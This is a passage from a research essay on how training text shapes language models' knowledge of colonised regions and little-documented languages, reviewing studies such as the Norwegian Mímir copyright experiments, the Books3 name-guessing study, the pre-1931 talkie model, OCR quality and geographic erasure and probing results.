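| High vitality | Strongholds, 33% | Invisible Giants, 27% |
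| Low vitality | Digital Echoes, 6% | Fading Voices, 36% |

The counts need some caution. Khanna and Li write that they divided the languages at the median, but they class 60 per cent as having "high" vitality, and no more than half can be above a median. Their charts put the dividing lines at zero, so they probably used the average instead. They also describe the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants as languages with millions of speakers. TransAnatolie's *Summary by language size*, a copy of an older Ethnologue page, lists only 347 languages with at least one million speakers, so most of the "giants" must have fewer than that. The standard versions of their detection programs recognise fewer than 200 languages, so thousands would score zero on web pages however much their speakers wrote.

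Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial rule. Their map shows that much of Africa has less digital presence than the vitality of its languages would predict, and much of Europe has more. They argue that if speaker numbers determined digital presence, it would rise with vitality, and it doesn't. This rules out speaker numbers as the whole explanation, but they did not test whether income or internet access would explain the pattern equally well.

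Other researchers have tested some of the alternatives. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) found that the economic output of a language's speakers predicted the number of research papers on it much better than the number of speakers did. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) covered 6,003 languages. Among those with at least one AI model on Hugging Face, speaker numbers explained about 30 per cent of the variation in how many models a language had. A combined measure of internet use, education and human development also predicted the number of models, even after accounting for existing data and tools. Both studies measured how much attention developers and researchers pay to a language, which is not quite the same as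 the amount of text in it.

Wealth also does not fully explain how many models a language has. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Several Saami languages in Finland have many models for their number of speakers, while Indigenous languages in the United States and Australia have few. Occhini and colleagues credit the European Union's support for minority languages and note that almost all of the roughly 116 languages with the most models are official languages of states or international bodies.

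*Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Vietnamese, with 86 million speakers, and Turkish, with 90 million, at 0.99 per cent of Common Crawl each, although Vietnam was a French colony and Turkey was never colonised. Tamil has about as many speakers as Vietnamese but one twenty-fifth of its share. Tamil Nadu, where most Tamil speakers live, is not much poorer than Vietnam, so income is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A more likely reason is that Vietnam's ministries and universities use Vietnamese, whereas educated Tamil speakers do much of their writing in English.

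This is the lasting effect of colonial languages that Smart and colleagues describe, since British rule made English the language of higher education in India. Income, internet access and official status may all be partly results of colonial history, so a comparison that controls for them will understate the effect of colonial rule. Khanna and Li's comparison doesn't control for them and will probably overstate it. The evidence supports a link to colonial rule, but not the claim that all former colonies fare the same.

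In Occhini and colleagues' analysis, languages with a Bible translation had more models. Held, Harris and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP*, a study of research on language software, that religious texts with close ties to colonial missions are often a main source of data for small languages. Missionaries narrowed the coverage gap for these languages, but with texts that carried their own message.

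### Why a text is missing

A count records every missing text as zero, although texts can be missing for at least four different reasons. Scanning more books helps with only one of them.

Nobody wrote down the recipe for Ashok's limestone brick. Knowledge like this can enter a corpus only if someone records it while a person who has it is alive and willing to talk.

Other knowledge is on paper or tape that nobody has digitised. Zach O'Hagan, a linguist at Berkeley, inherited the field diaries, notes and recordings of Gerald Weiss, an anthropologist who worked in the Amazon. According to Popular Science, the materials contain an unusual amount of information about plants and animals, including comparisons of species names between Ashaninka and related dialects. Scanning and transcribing such material would make it accessible to AI developers.

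Libraries have also scanned pages that OCR software cannot read. Clerks in the hill states around Sirmur once kept records in varieties of Takri, a script that was added only in 2012 to Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. Takri ledgers are as easy to scan as gazetteers, but most OCR programs do not support the script and would return nonsense, so these records need better software rather than more scanning.

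And some people keep their knowledge to themselves on purpose.

Even a written, readable text may not reach the user. Dennison describes SEVA, an Indian non-profit organisation that has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming and animal care. Funders want scientific proof that the practices work, and universities have little reason to test them. A senior manager of a farming chatbot with more than 8 million users told Dennison that the chatbot leaves out local methods missing from the research literature, because published research is easier to defend if the advice goes wrong. This caution has some merit. Dennison's father took a herbal oil for a tumour that later disappeared, but Dennison still doubts that the oil was the reason.

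### Knowledge that people withhold

Held and colleagues write that many communities do not want digital archives or language technology, especially under an outsider's control. They reject the view that every gap is a fault and that a model should learn as much as possible about everyone. Researchers, they say, should begin by asking whether speakers see any benefit in the technology. Nokwanda Makunga, a plant biologist in South Africa, told Popular Science that healers do not always share what they know with people who don't speak their language. South Africa long outlawed traditional medicine as witchcraft, and even carrying herbs could be illegal, so people had good reason to be discreet.

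Publishing sacred knowledge can itself do harm. In 1940, Pitjantjatjara men in central Australia showed the anthropologist Charles Mountford ceremonies and sites that women, children and uninitiated men in their community must not know about. Mountford published the material in his 1976 book *Nomads of the Australian Desert*. The men went to court, and a judge stopped the book's sale in the Northern Territory because they had told Mountford these things in confidence. In a tally of digitised books, a scan of this one would count as a gain in Indigenous knowledge, but for the men who sued, it would repeat the breach of confidence by exposing the material to anyone with a chatbot.

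But withholding knowledge also has a drawback, because outsiders have already written about most of these communities and their books stay in the corpus regardless. Held and colleagues note that descriptions of all places and cultures come most often from internet users in richer countries. If the people of Sirmur kept their rites entirely private, Hunter's remark about "superstitious adoration and dread" might be most of what a model had to go on.

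A community can sometimes publish a statement that an outsider's book is wrong, or that its author broke a promise, without describing the ceremony itself. It can also share some material under its own rules of access. Neither step removes the older book, but a model could then learn from the objection too.

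## Experiments that add books to training or take them out

Few groups have trained the same language model with and without a whole collection of books to see what the books contribute, because training one version can take tens of thousands of hours of computing on expensive chips. The National Library of Norway did so because of a dispute over money.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

In November 2023, Norwegian rights-holders' organisations demanded payment for the use of their works to train AI. According to the National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024), the government told the library to find out how much such works improve a model. The library and two universities had six months to do it.

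Norway suits an experiment like this because very little Norwegian print remains unscanned. The library receives a copy of what Norwegian publishers issue, and it has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85 per cent of the newspapers ever published in the country.

De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, describe two corpora. The base corpus has 40.1 billion words from web pages, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code, and books and newspapers that are out of copyright or free to reuse. The extended corpus has 82.1 billion words. It adds 18.1 billion from copyrighted books, 9.1 billion from copyrighted newspapers, and almost 15 billion from other sources, mostly web pages and code. The team included this other material to keep the proportions of the different languages the same, so the two corpora differ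 in more than copyrighted works.

The team trained a model with 7 billion parameters from scratch on each corpus. Each model was trained on about 256 billion tokens, which took about three passes through the base corpus and about two through the extended corpus. The team made two more models by starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, and continuing its training on one corpus or the other. To separate the effects of different kinds of text, the team also trained the finished base model for another 10,000 steps on each of nine subsets of the copyrighted material.

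The test suite has 28 tasks covering nine skills, including reading comprehension, translation, summarising, Norwegian grammar and world knowledge. Each skill has a score out of 100, and the total is the sum of the nine:

| Training text | Total score | Change from base | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base corpus | 414.0 | | 41.10 |
| Extended corpus | 441.8 | +6.7% | 43.40 |
| Base, then non-fiction books and newspapers | 441.0 | +6.5% | 41.85 |
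| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% | 41.55 |
| Base, then books written in Norwegian | 427.9 | +3.4% | 41.56 |
| Base, then non-fiction books | 427.4 | +3.2% | 41.06 |
| Base, then translated books | 409.5 | −1.1% | 40.97 |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% | 39.74 |

De la Rosa and colleagues' detailed scores show that adding either fiction or translated books lowered the total score, although they write that only fiction did. Many translated books are probably novels, so the two results may have the same cause.

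Newspapers helped mainly with language. They raised the score for Norwegian grammar and idiom by 20 points and the score for translation by 11. The total gain across all skills was only 26 points, so the other skills got slightly worse on balance.

Fiction made the models' writing more varied, but it lowered their scores for reading comprehension, summarising and translation. Among the models trained on a subset, the one trained on fiction also did worst in grammar and punctuation, which included a test on commas. The National Library of Norway calls this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, whose novels have very few full stops.

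Part of the loss may come from repetition. The fiction subset is small, so the model went through it more than five times in those 10,000 steps, compared with about twice for the newspapers. No comparison model was trained for the extra 10,000 steps on more of the base corpus, so the gains over the base model may come partly from the additional training itself. Comparisons between the subsets are fairer because they all had the same number of steps.

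The copyrighted works made much less difference to the models that started from Mistral 7B. Their totals were 480.3 without the works and 483.0 with them, a gain of 0.6 per cent. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that extensively trained models gain less from more text, or that Mistral's undisclosed training data already contained similar books. Most developers who want a model for a smaller language start from an existing one, so they could probably expect a gain closer to 0.6 per cent than to 6.7 per cent.

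### Woollen socks

One of the 28 tasks tests local knowledge. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (2025) describes its questions, about 4,900 of them, taken from more than 500 quizzes on Norwegian language and culture by NRK, Norway's public broadcaster. A sample question in *NorEval* (2025), which describes the test suite, asks what "læsta" means in North Norwegian speech. The choices are friends, something to read, peace and quiet, and woollen socks (the correct answer).

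The published table combines the quiz with questions modelled on an American science test into one world knowledge score, so the quiz has no separate result. Non-fiction books made no difference to this combined score, newspapers raised it by less than half a point and fiction lowered it by more than one point. The extended corpus added 2.3 points. For the models that started from Mistral, the copyrighted works lowered the score from 53.3 to 51.5. The team trained each model only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

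The combined score is also a poor measure of what a model knows about Norway. Mistral 7B scored 58.9 before any of this Norwegian training, higher than any of the project's own models. A model trained mainly on English is unlikely to be best at North Norwegian dialect, so its lead probably comes from the science questions. In the combined score, a loss on those questions could hide a gain in local knowledge.

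The team also post-trained the four main models on nearly 5,000 examples of instructions and good answers. This cut the extended model's lead over the base model from 28 points to 13 in the total score, but its lead in world knowledge grew slightly, from 2.3 points to 3.1. That fits the view that post-training changes how a model answers more than what it knows.

### Guessing names from pirated books

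The Norwegian team could choose what its models trained on, but outsiders cannot do that with commercial models. *Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) instead compares books that happened to be in Books3 with books that were not. Books3 is the collection of pirated e-books that Meta used for its first Llama models. The sample has 12,916 books, of which 6,349 are in Books3.

They measured what a model knew about each book by making it guess names. They took about 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from every book, each containing exactly one name, and blanked out the name, which could be that of a person, place, organisation, building or vehicle. In a passage from Rick Riordan's children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, for example, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the correct answer is "Grover". The instructions left out the book's title and required a guess even if the model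 was unsure.

The task is very hard without having seen the book. People score close to zero on similar tests, and the six models averaged between 4 and 16 per cent.

Comparing scores for books inside and outside Books3 would not be enough to show the effect of training on Books3. Pirates tend to copy books that people want to read, and people also quote and review those books online, so a model might score higher on them without having trained on that dataset.

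Jia and Nagaraj dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, which changes who receives a treatment but has no other effect on the outcome, like a lottery in a medical trial. Their instrument is the year of publication. Books3 came from a pirate library called Bibliotik, which seems to have been busiest in the 2010s, and almost 14 per cent of the titles date from 2013 and 2014 alone. Jia and Nagaraj argue that a book from 2018 was much more likely to be in the collection than one from 2022, for reasons that have little to do with the book itself.

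They began by calculating each year's share of the collection:

share = Books3 titles first published that year ÷ all Books3 titles

Next they used the share to predict whether each book in their sample was in Books3. Leaving out the terms for popularity, the prediction is:

predicted inclusion = *a* + 7.7 × share

A book from a year with 7 per cent of the titles is thus more likely to be in Books3 than a book from a year with 1 per cent, by 7.7 × 0.06, or 46 percentage points. Finally, they estimated how accuracy changes with the predicted value rather than with actual membership:

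accuracy = *c* + *d* × predicted inclusion

The number *d* is the estimated effect of being in Books3. Two books from the same year and popularity group get the same prediction, so a book's individual appeal to pirates cannot affect the result.

| Model | Average accuracy | Effect of Books3, percentage points | Effect relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21.0% |
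| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 8.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0.1 | none detectable |

The widely quoted gains of 21 to 23 per cent therefore amount to between two and three more correct names in every hundred.

The effect was larger for less popular books, which Jia and Nagaraj identified by counting reviews on the website Goodreads. Their explanation is that a model can learn about a famous book from summaries, reviews and quotations, but may have only the text of an obscure one to learn from. The effect may also be larger for little-documented places such as Siralkoppa, but the study sorted books by popularity, not by how well documented their subjects are.

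For the most popular books, those with more than 1,000 reviews, being in Books3 seemed to lower accuracy. Jia and Nagaraj call this puzzling. It may be a side effect of the instrument, because popular books from years that Books3 hardly covers include old classics such as *The Catcher in the Rye*, which models learn about from many other copies.

The instrument also has a problem with recent books. It assumes that publication year affects accuracy only through Books3. But GPT-3.5's training data stop in 2021, so the model would do badly on a novel from 2022 even if Books3 had never existed. That would make the effect of Books3 look larger than it is.

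The source of the book texts probably also makes the effect look smaller. Jia and Nagaraj needed the full text of every book in the sample and took it from the pirate library LibGen, so a developer who trained on LibGen would have given its model the comparison books as well.

The estimates also depend on how the analysis uses publication year. When Jia and Nagaraj compared books from 2011 to 2020 with all the others, even the smallest Llama model appeared to gain 1.1 points, whereas the instrumental-variable estimate showed no gain. The direction of the effect in the larger models is fairly convincing, but its exact size is less certain.

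### Is guessing names worth measuring?

In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Matthew Sag, a law professor who writes about copyright and AI, accepts that Books3 left a measurable trace in the models but objects to the study calling this "performance". Other researchers had invented the name-guessing task to detect memorised books. He argues that useful abilities such as summarising, reasoning and following instructions have little to do with supplying a missing name, and that a better statistical method doesn't help if it measures something too narrow. In his view, the scores reveal "almost nothing" about how good a model is.

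Sag is right about general performance. Jia and Nagaraj themselves call the test narrow, yet in their abstract they write of performance and recommend the findings to policymakers. Mímir also supports Sag's caution. Its non-fiction books improved the total score by 3.2 per cent but did not change the world knowledge score, so different tests of the same books can give very different results.

*Stacked from One* (2026), a paper on helping models handle longer texts, provides some evidence from a broader measure. It reports higher perplexity when Books3 was left out of continued training. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so a higher value means worse prediction. The test texts were scientific papers, mathematical proofs and old books rather than passages chosen from Books3. However, a model that predicts text well is not necessarily useful, and Sag's objection also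 partly applies to this result.

The objection that the test is narrow matters less for knowledge of places, where narrowness is almost an advantage. A person who asks who ruled Sirmur in 1815 wants one particular name, and a model that cannot recall names from obscure books will not supply it.

The task gives the model the book's own wording, so the model might complete a sentence from a history of Sirmur with the right name but still fail to answer when a user asks about the rani in different words. Testing usable knowledge would require questions worded differently from the book.

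### A model of English print up to 1930

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) removed modern text from training instead of adding books to it. *Introducing talkie* presents their model, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The corpus consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American copyright on works up to that date has expired.

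Much of this text comes from Harvard, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Data Trained This AI Model*. It includes the digitised books whose dates and languages the Harvard team counted. The makers left offensive views in the corpus, since removing them would distort the historical record, but the public demonstration has some moderation.

talkie-lm trained a second model, *talkie-web-13b-base*, for comparison. According to its model card, it has the same architecture as the first and was trained on the same number of tokens, but its text came from FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. Any difference between the two models should therefore come mainly from the training text.

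The two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Many of the questions in those tests concern things that did not exist in 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed them, the gap shrank by roughly half.

They suspect that the other half comes from scanning errors and from the subjects that old print covers. A third possible cause is that people who write test questions today choose topics that interest people today, and even a question about ancient Rome may reflect how modern websites cover it. Talkie might well have come out ahead on a test written in 1930. The remaining gap therefore cannot be used to estimate how much knowledge old books lack.

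In another test the team measured how well talkie predicted nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from *The New York Times*. Bits per byte, which are higher when prediction is worse, rose for events after 1930, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Most African colonies became independent in those decades, but they were also the years of the space race and the early computer industry. The results are not broken down by subject, so they don't show whether the end of empire was harder for the model to predict than the moon landing.

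### Later facts in old books

The corpus contained some later text. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, with some dates wrong. The version with 13 billion parameters can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

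Such facts get in through wrong dates in library catalogues and through introductions and footnotes that editors add to later editions. This is a particular risk for research on colonial writing. A modern reprint of a Victorian gazetteer may open with a historian's criticism of it, and the library catalogue may still list the reprint under the original date.

It is difficult to tell how much text from after a model's cut-off date has leaked into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), the paper on TypewriterLM, compares how well several models predict text from before and after their own cut-off dates. The untuned version of talkie needs 41 per cent more bits per byte for the later text, TypewriterLM needs 30 per cent more, and a modern Llama model with a cut-off in 2023 needs 42 per cent more. Llama's figure is about the same as talkie's, so the ratio evidently depends on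 other things besides leakage, such as which texts the researchers chose. TypewriterLM's lower figure therefore may not mean that more later text leaked into its training data.

The chat version of talkie has a further modern influence. The team began its post-training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopaedias from the period to avoid modern examples, but then used Anthropic's Claude to rate talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this shapes the model's behaviour, and after such training the earlier version answered in lists like those on modern websites. The untuned model is therefore better for studying the attitudes of old books.

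Training on old text doesn't guarantee a good imitation of a particular period. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. When asked to write in a nineteenth-century style, it sounded too modern, probably because its corpus contains more text from the later decades. Any colonial perspective it shows is therefore likely to resemble that of the 1920s more than that of the 1850s.

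Levine and colleagues planned to release a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. In May their Hugging Face page listed only the two versions of talkie and the twin, all with 13 billion parameters. The larger model had probably not appeared by September, when *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### What bad scans cost

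The talkie team also tested the effect of scanning errors, which is relevant to every digitised collection. They trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared the results on 63 tests. With the same amount of computing, text from conventional OCR software gave only 30 per cent of the learning efficiency of human-transcribed text. Cleaning the OCR text with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70 per cent.

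In the scanned version of one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Because" has become "J)ecause", stray symbols break up many words, and parts of lines are missing. Newer OCR programs that use language models make fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts into old text. The team is therefore building its own OCR software for historical documents.

Token counts therefore overstate how useful scanned collections are. A model can learn much less from a billion tokens of badly scanned books than from a billion tokens of web pages, which were digital from the start.

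The experiment used English texts, and its average over 63 tests doesn't show the effect on rare names separately. OCR errors probably do more damage to these names. "London" appears spelt correctly so often that the errors hardly matter, but if a village appears five times in the corpus and the software garbles three of them, a model has only two correct mentions to learn from. The damage would be greater still in languages that OCR software handles badly. For rarely mentioned places, rescanning or retranscribing books that libraries already have might help as much as finding new ones.

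### An experiment on colonised places

None of these three studies measured colonial perspective, and none of them tested what models know about colonised places.

Norway's schools suppressed the languages of the Indigenous Sámi people for generations. The Mímir team's table of languages lists Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, English and the two written forms of Norwegian, but no Sámi language. The project tested for bias by race, religion and geography, among other things, but its published score combines these results with those from a test of common misconceptions. Adding copyrighted works lowered the combined score for the models trained from scratch and raised it for those that began as Mistral.

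Jia and Nagaraj included place names among the words to guess, but they report one score per book and do not divide the books by region. Levine and colleagues warn users that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts, though they do not measure which values. Historians have since criticised some of talkie's answers, but no one has systematically compared the values the twins reflect.

The closest existing precedent for an experiment on local knowledge is *BertaQA* (2024), which asks trivia questions about Basque culture and about the wider world, all in both Basque and English. Researchers had trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Basque text, which improved its answers about Basque culture, even when the questions were in English. The retrained model answered questions about Basque culture best in Basque and questions about the wider world best in English. Scoring the two groups separately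 revealed a gain in local knowledge that a combined score like Mímir's could have hidden.

A researcher could join this kind of test to Mímir's cheaper design. The starting point would be a finished model whose corpus contained few books about, say, Java or the hill states around Sirmur. The researcher would then continue its training in four ways, with the same number of steps and the same number of repetitions of each text:

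| Version | Added text |
|---|---|
| Control | More of the original corpus |
| Colonial | Gazetteers, officials' memoirs and missionaries' accounts |
| Local | Books and newspapers by people from the region |
| Mixed | Half colonial and half local |

People from the region would write questions in their own words to test what each version of the model knows. The researcher would sort the questions by whether the answer is in the colonial texts, the local texts, both or neither. If the version trained on local texts did better than the one trained on colonial texts only on questions whose answers are in the local texts, the gain would come from the content of those texts and not just from extra training.

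To measure perspective, the researcher could use pairs of sentences that report the same event in different terms, such as "the sepoys mutinied in 1857" and "the Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857". Each version of the model would score both sentences:

lean = bits per byte of the second wording − bits per byte of the first

A positive number means that the model finds the colonial wording more predictable. Some of that may only reflect which words are common in English, so the control version's result has to come off:

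effect of the colonial books = lean of the colonial version − lean of the control

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used a double subtraction like this for models trained on Polish text from before 1918. It compared 14 terms from after 1918 with 14 older ones. The larger of its two models needed 3.06 more bits per byte for the newer terms, while Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 0.13 fewer. The difference of 3.19 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.56 to 3.81. Fourteen terms in each set were enough to detect a large difference in vocabulary between periods, but a difference in judgement would probably be smaller and need many more pairs.

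Testing a model with sentence pairs cannot reveal what it leaves out, as Hunter left out the rani. Historians and people from the region would therefore also have to rate longer answers generated before and after post-training, without knowing which version of the model each answer came from.

A large research group could run such an experiment. Most of Mímir's 10,000-step runs took between 4,800 and 9,100 hours of chip time. At 7,500 hours each, training all four versions three times would take 90,000 hours, a third of what Mímir used in total. Finding enough local text would be harder. Mímir had 5.3 billion words of Norwegian fiction and still repeated it more than five times during training, and no hill state has a library of that size. The researcher would have to use fewer training steps or study a larger region such as Java.

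A smaller test needs no training. Anyone can download talkie and its twin and give both the sentence pairs. The result would show whether English print from before 1931, taken as a whole, favours the colonial wording more than the modern web does, but not which books were responsible.

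## How often a place is named and how well a model knows it

Counting place names in a corpus takes far less computing than training a model on it, so researchers can check, for most of the world's countries at once, whether a model does better on places that its training text mentions more often. The best-known studies of this kind date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models far weaker than today's. Their scores don't describe current models, but later tests have reproduced some of the findings and complicated others.

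### Which country follows "I live in"

Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, measured which countries a model neglects when it completes sentences such as "I live in". They took the probability that the model gave to each of 127 countries and rescaled these probabilities to add up to one. Since the models had learnt from English text, the benchmark was each country's share of English speakers:

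ratio = share of English speakers ÷ probability from the model

A country counts as erased if its ratio is above 3, a threshold they chose on mathematical grounds. The erased countries together determine the model's score:

erasure = sum of (share of English speakers × ln ratio) over the erased countries

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, made "I live in Canada" nine times as likely as "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Per English speaker, Pakistan got about a thirty-sixth of Canada's probability. Suppose, in round numbers, that Pakistan has 7 per cent of the English speakers and a model gives it 0.7 per cent of the probability. The ratio of the first share to the second is 10, so Pakistan counts as erased and adds 0.07 × ln 10, or 0.16, to the score. A country with the same ratio but only 0.1 per cent of the speakers would add 0.002, so the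 score mostly reflects countries with many English speakers.

Schwöbel and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with 20 billion parameters, on 955 wordings of the sentence. All ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini. Another 17 countries were erased by at least one model, and 105 were erased by none.

Britain once ruled all five countries except Madagascar. British rule is also why the other four have so many English speakers, which raises their benchmark. Speaker counts are often self-reported, and people who speak English may write mostly in another language. If the benchmark were people who publish in English, Pakistan's ratio would probably be smaller. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that any claim of erasure must specify a better alternative. The alternative here is a model that names countries in proportion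 to their English speakers, which is one of several reasonable choices.

To look for a cause, Schwöbel and colleagues counted country names in the Pile, a public corpus on which some of the models had trained. The largest of these models, GPT-NeoX, had an erasure score of 0.46 against the speaker numbers, and so did the Pile. When they compared the model with the Pile, the score fell to 0.08, so the model had largely reproduced the proportions of its training text. Model size made little difference. They call the match between model and training text a strong correlation and say they did not establish the cause experimentally.

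They also tried to reduce erasure by training the smallest GPT-2 further, with the erasure score as the penalty. On sentences held back from this training, average erasure fell from 0.607 to 0.007, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 5 per cent. A stricter version, which penalised every mismatch and not just large ones, raised perplexity by almost 20 per cent. The method worked less well on sentences with verbs that did not appear in the further training, such as "reside".

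This training contained no information about Pakistan beyond its name. It made the model name the country more often, which reduces representational skew in the output but does not narrow any coverage gap.

Models still seem to default to a rich English-speaking country. *The Culture Within* (2026) examined the internal states of newer models and found that, when a question named no country, the state was already closest to the one produced by naming the United States.

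### Reading coordinates from a model

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, measured something closer to knowledge. They gave models the question "Where is X in the world?" for 39,504 places and recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, at the last token of each name. They then fitted a simple formula to 80 per cent of the places:

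latitude = *a* + *b*₁*h*₁ + *b*₂*h*₂ + …

Each *h* is one activation, and the fitting procedure chooses *a* and the *b*s. A second formula gives the longitude. Researchers call such a formula a probe. It does not change the model. Researchers test how well it works on the remaining 20 per cent of places, which were not used to fit it.

Even tiny models produced a recognisable world map, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. Godey and colleagues also counted country names in a sample of the Pile. The more often a country appeared, the smaller the errors for places in it, though the correlation was mild and not statistically significant for the smallest model. A place's own population made no difference. They did not count town names because many are ambiguous. A search for Fully, a town in Switzerland, would also find every use of the English word "fully". The study therefore can't show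 whether a model locates Nahan less accurately than Shimla because fewer texts mention it.

They measured inequality between countries with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. With each pair of countries counted once, it is:

Gini = sum of the differences in error between pairs ÷ (number of countries × sum of errors)

The Gini coefficient rose with model size, and Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased. Suppose a small model has errors of 10 and 20 for two countries, and a large one has errors of 5 and 15. The difference is 10 in both cases, but the Gini coefficient rises from 10 ÷ (2 × 30) = 0.17 to 10 ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.25. Both errors fall, but the second goes from twice the first to three times. The actual results resemble this, since errors fell on every continent without the gaps narrowing significantly. The relative gap grew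 with model size, but a user in a country that the models locate poorly would still do better with a larger one.

Some of the inequality may come from the method. The errors were large in Oceania, whose islands lie on both sides of the line where longitude jumps from +180 to −180 degrees. Neighbouring islands can therefore have longitudes almost 360 degrees apart, which a simple formula of this kind handles badly.

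A probe can also give a good result when the model knows less than the result suggests. Godey and colleagues cite an earlier study that recovered the positions of places in Middle-earth from which names occur together in *The Lord of the Rings*. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the coordinate test with fixed word vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the words a given word tends to appear with. These explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 90 per cent for Meta's Llama 2. Most of Llama's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and within countries every method did poorly. A probe that located Nahan correctly might show only that the name often appears near "Himachal" and "Shimla".

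### Whose English the models predict

A model can also be better or worse at predicting how people in a place write. Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024), in *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, collected English tweets from the areas around 927 airports in 130 countries. To keep the topics similar, they built samples with one tweet for each of 250 common words, such as "money" and "school". They then measured perplexity for two families of models from 2022, Meta's OPT and the multilingual BLOOM. In this selection from their results, zero is the world average and a negative number means better prediction:

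| Country | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| China | −0.04 | −0.29 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Pakistan | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |

The models predicted English tweets from China better than those from India, where English is an official language, possibly because foreign residents write many of the English tweets sent from Chinese cities, while Indians often mix in words from other languages. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar local names can raise perplexity, as can unfamiliar grammar.

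Dunn and colleagues looked separately at each country's population, its income per person and the amount of international air travel at each airport. None of these explained the pattern, though a combination might. The type of English in the corpora is probably part of the explanation. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) examined six widely used corpora and found that they lean towards American spelling and vocabulary. The six include BookCorpus, the collection of novels used to train BERT.

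How often a model names a country is evidently a poor guide to how well it predicts what people there write. Nigeria was among the countries that all ten models in the erasure study erased, yet both model families predicted Nigerian tweets almost as well as the average. OpenLLaMA, one of the ten, did not erase India, but Indian tweets were among the hardest to predict.

### Same corpus, different scores

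Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *HERB* that the choice of corpus was not the main factor in regional bias. They gave four models sentences of the form "People in [region] are [description]", using 112 adjectives and occupations as descriptions. For each region, they listed scores for how likely each description was according to the model. The bias score depends on how much these lists differ between neighbouring regions, so a model counts as biased if it describes neighbouring regions very differently.

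RoBERTa and BART trained on the same corpora, but RoBERTa scored 3.23 and BART 0.57. BERT and ALBERT, which shared a different set, scored 2.32 and 3.30. Models trained on the same text can score differently, so a corpus count alone cannot predict how a model will behave.

However, the comparison does not show that text matters little, because the models also differed in design and training method, and both sets of corpora included BookCorpus. A fair test would train the same design on very different corpora. Li and colleagues came closer to this when they trained BERT further on 2,240 prejudiced sentences about regions. Its bias score rose.

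The score also reflects little of what a model knows, and stereotyping can improve it. A model that described every African country in the same words would count as unbiased towards Africa.

Faisal and Anastasopoulos argue in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models* (2022) that models exaggerate the imbalance in how often text mentions different countries. They had models write about 112,000 sentences per language and linked the people, places and organisations in them to countries. The United States accounted for about 11.5 per cent, and the ten most common countries had a larger share than in a set of news sentences. But the researchers had aimed for 100 news sentences about each country, so that set was probably more balanced than ordinary news, and it was not the models' training data. The close match between GPT-NeoX and the Pile is better evidence, and it suggests little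 exaggeration.

### Tests of newer models

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) confirmed the link between repetition and recall with more specific counts, using OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data. The number of times a fact appeared in that data strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, and this relationship emerged early in training. The probability of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This is one reason to expect new text to matter most for little-documented towns such as Siralkoppa.

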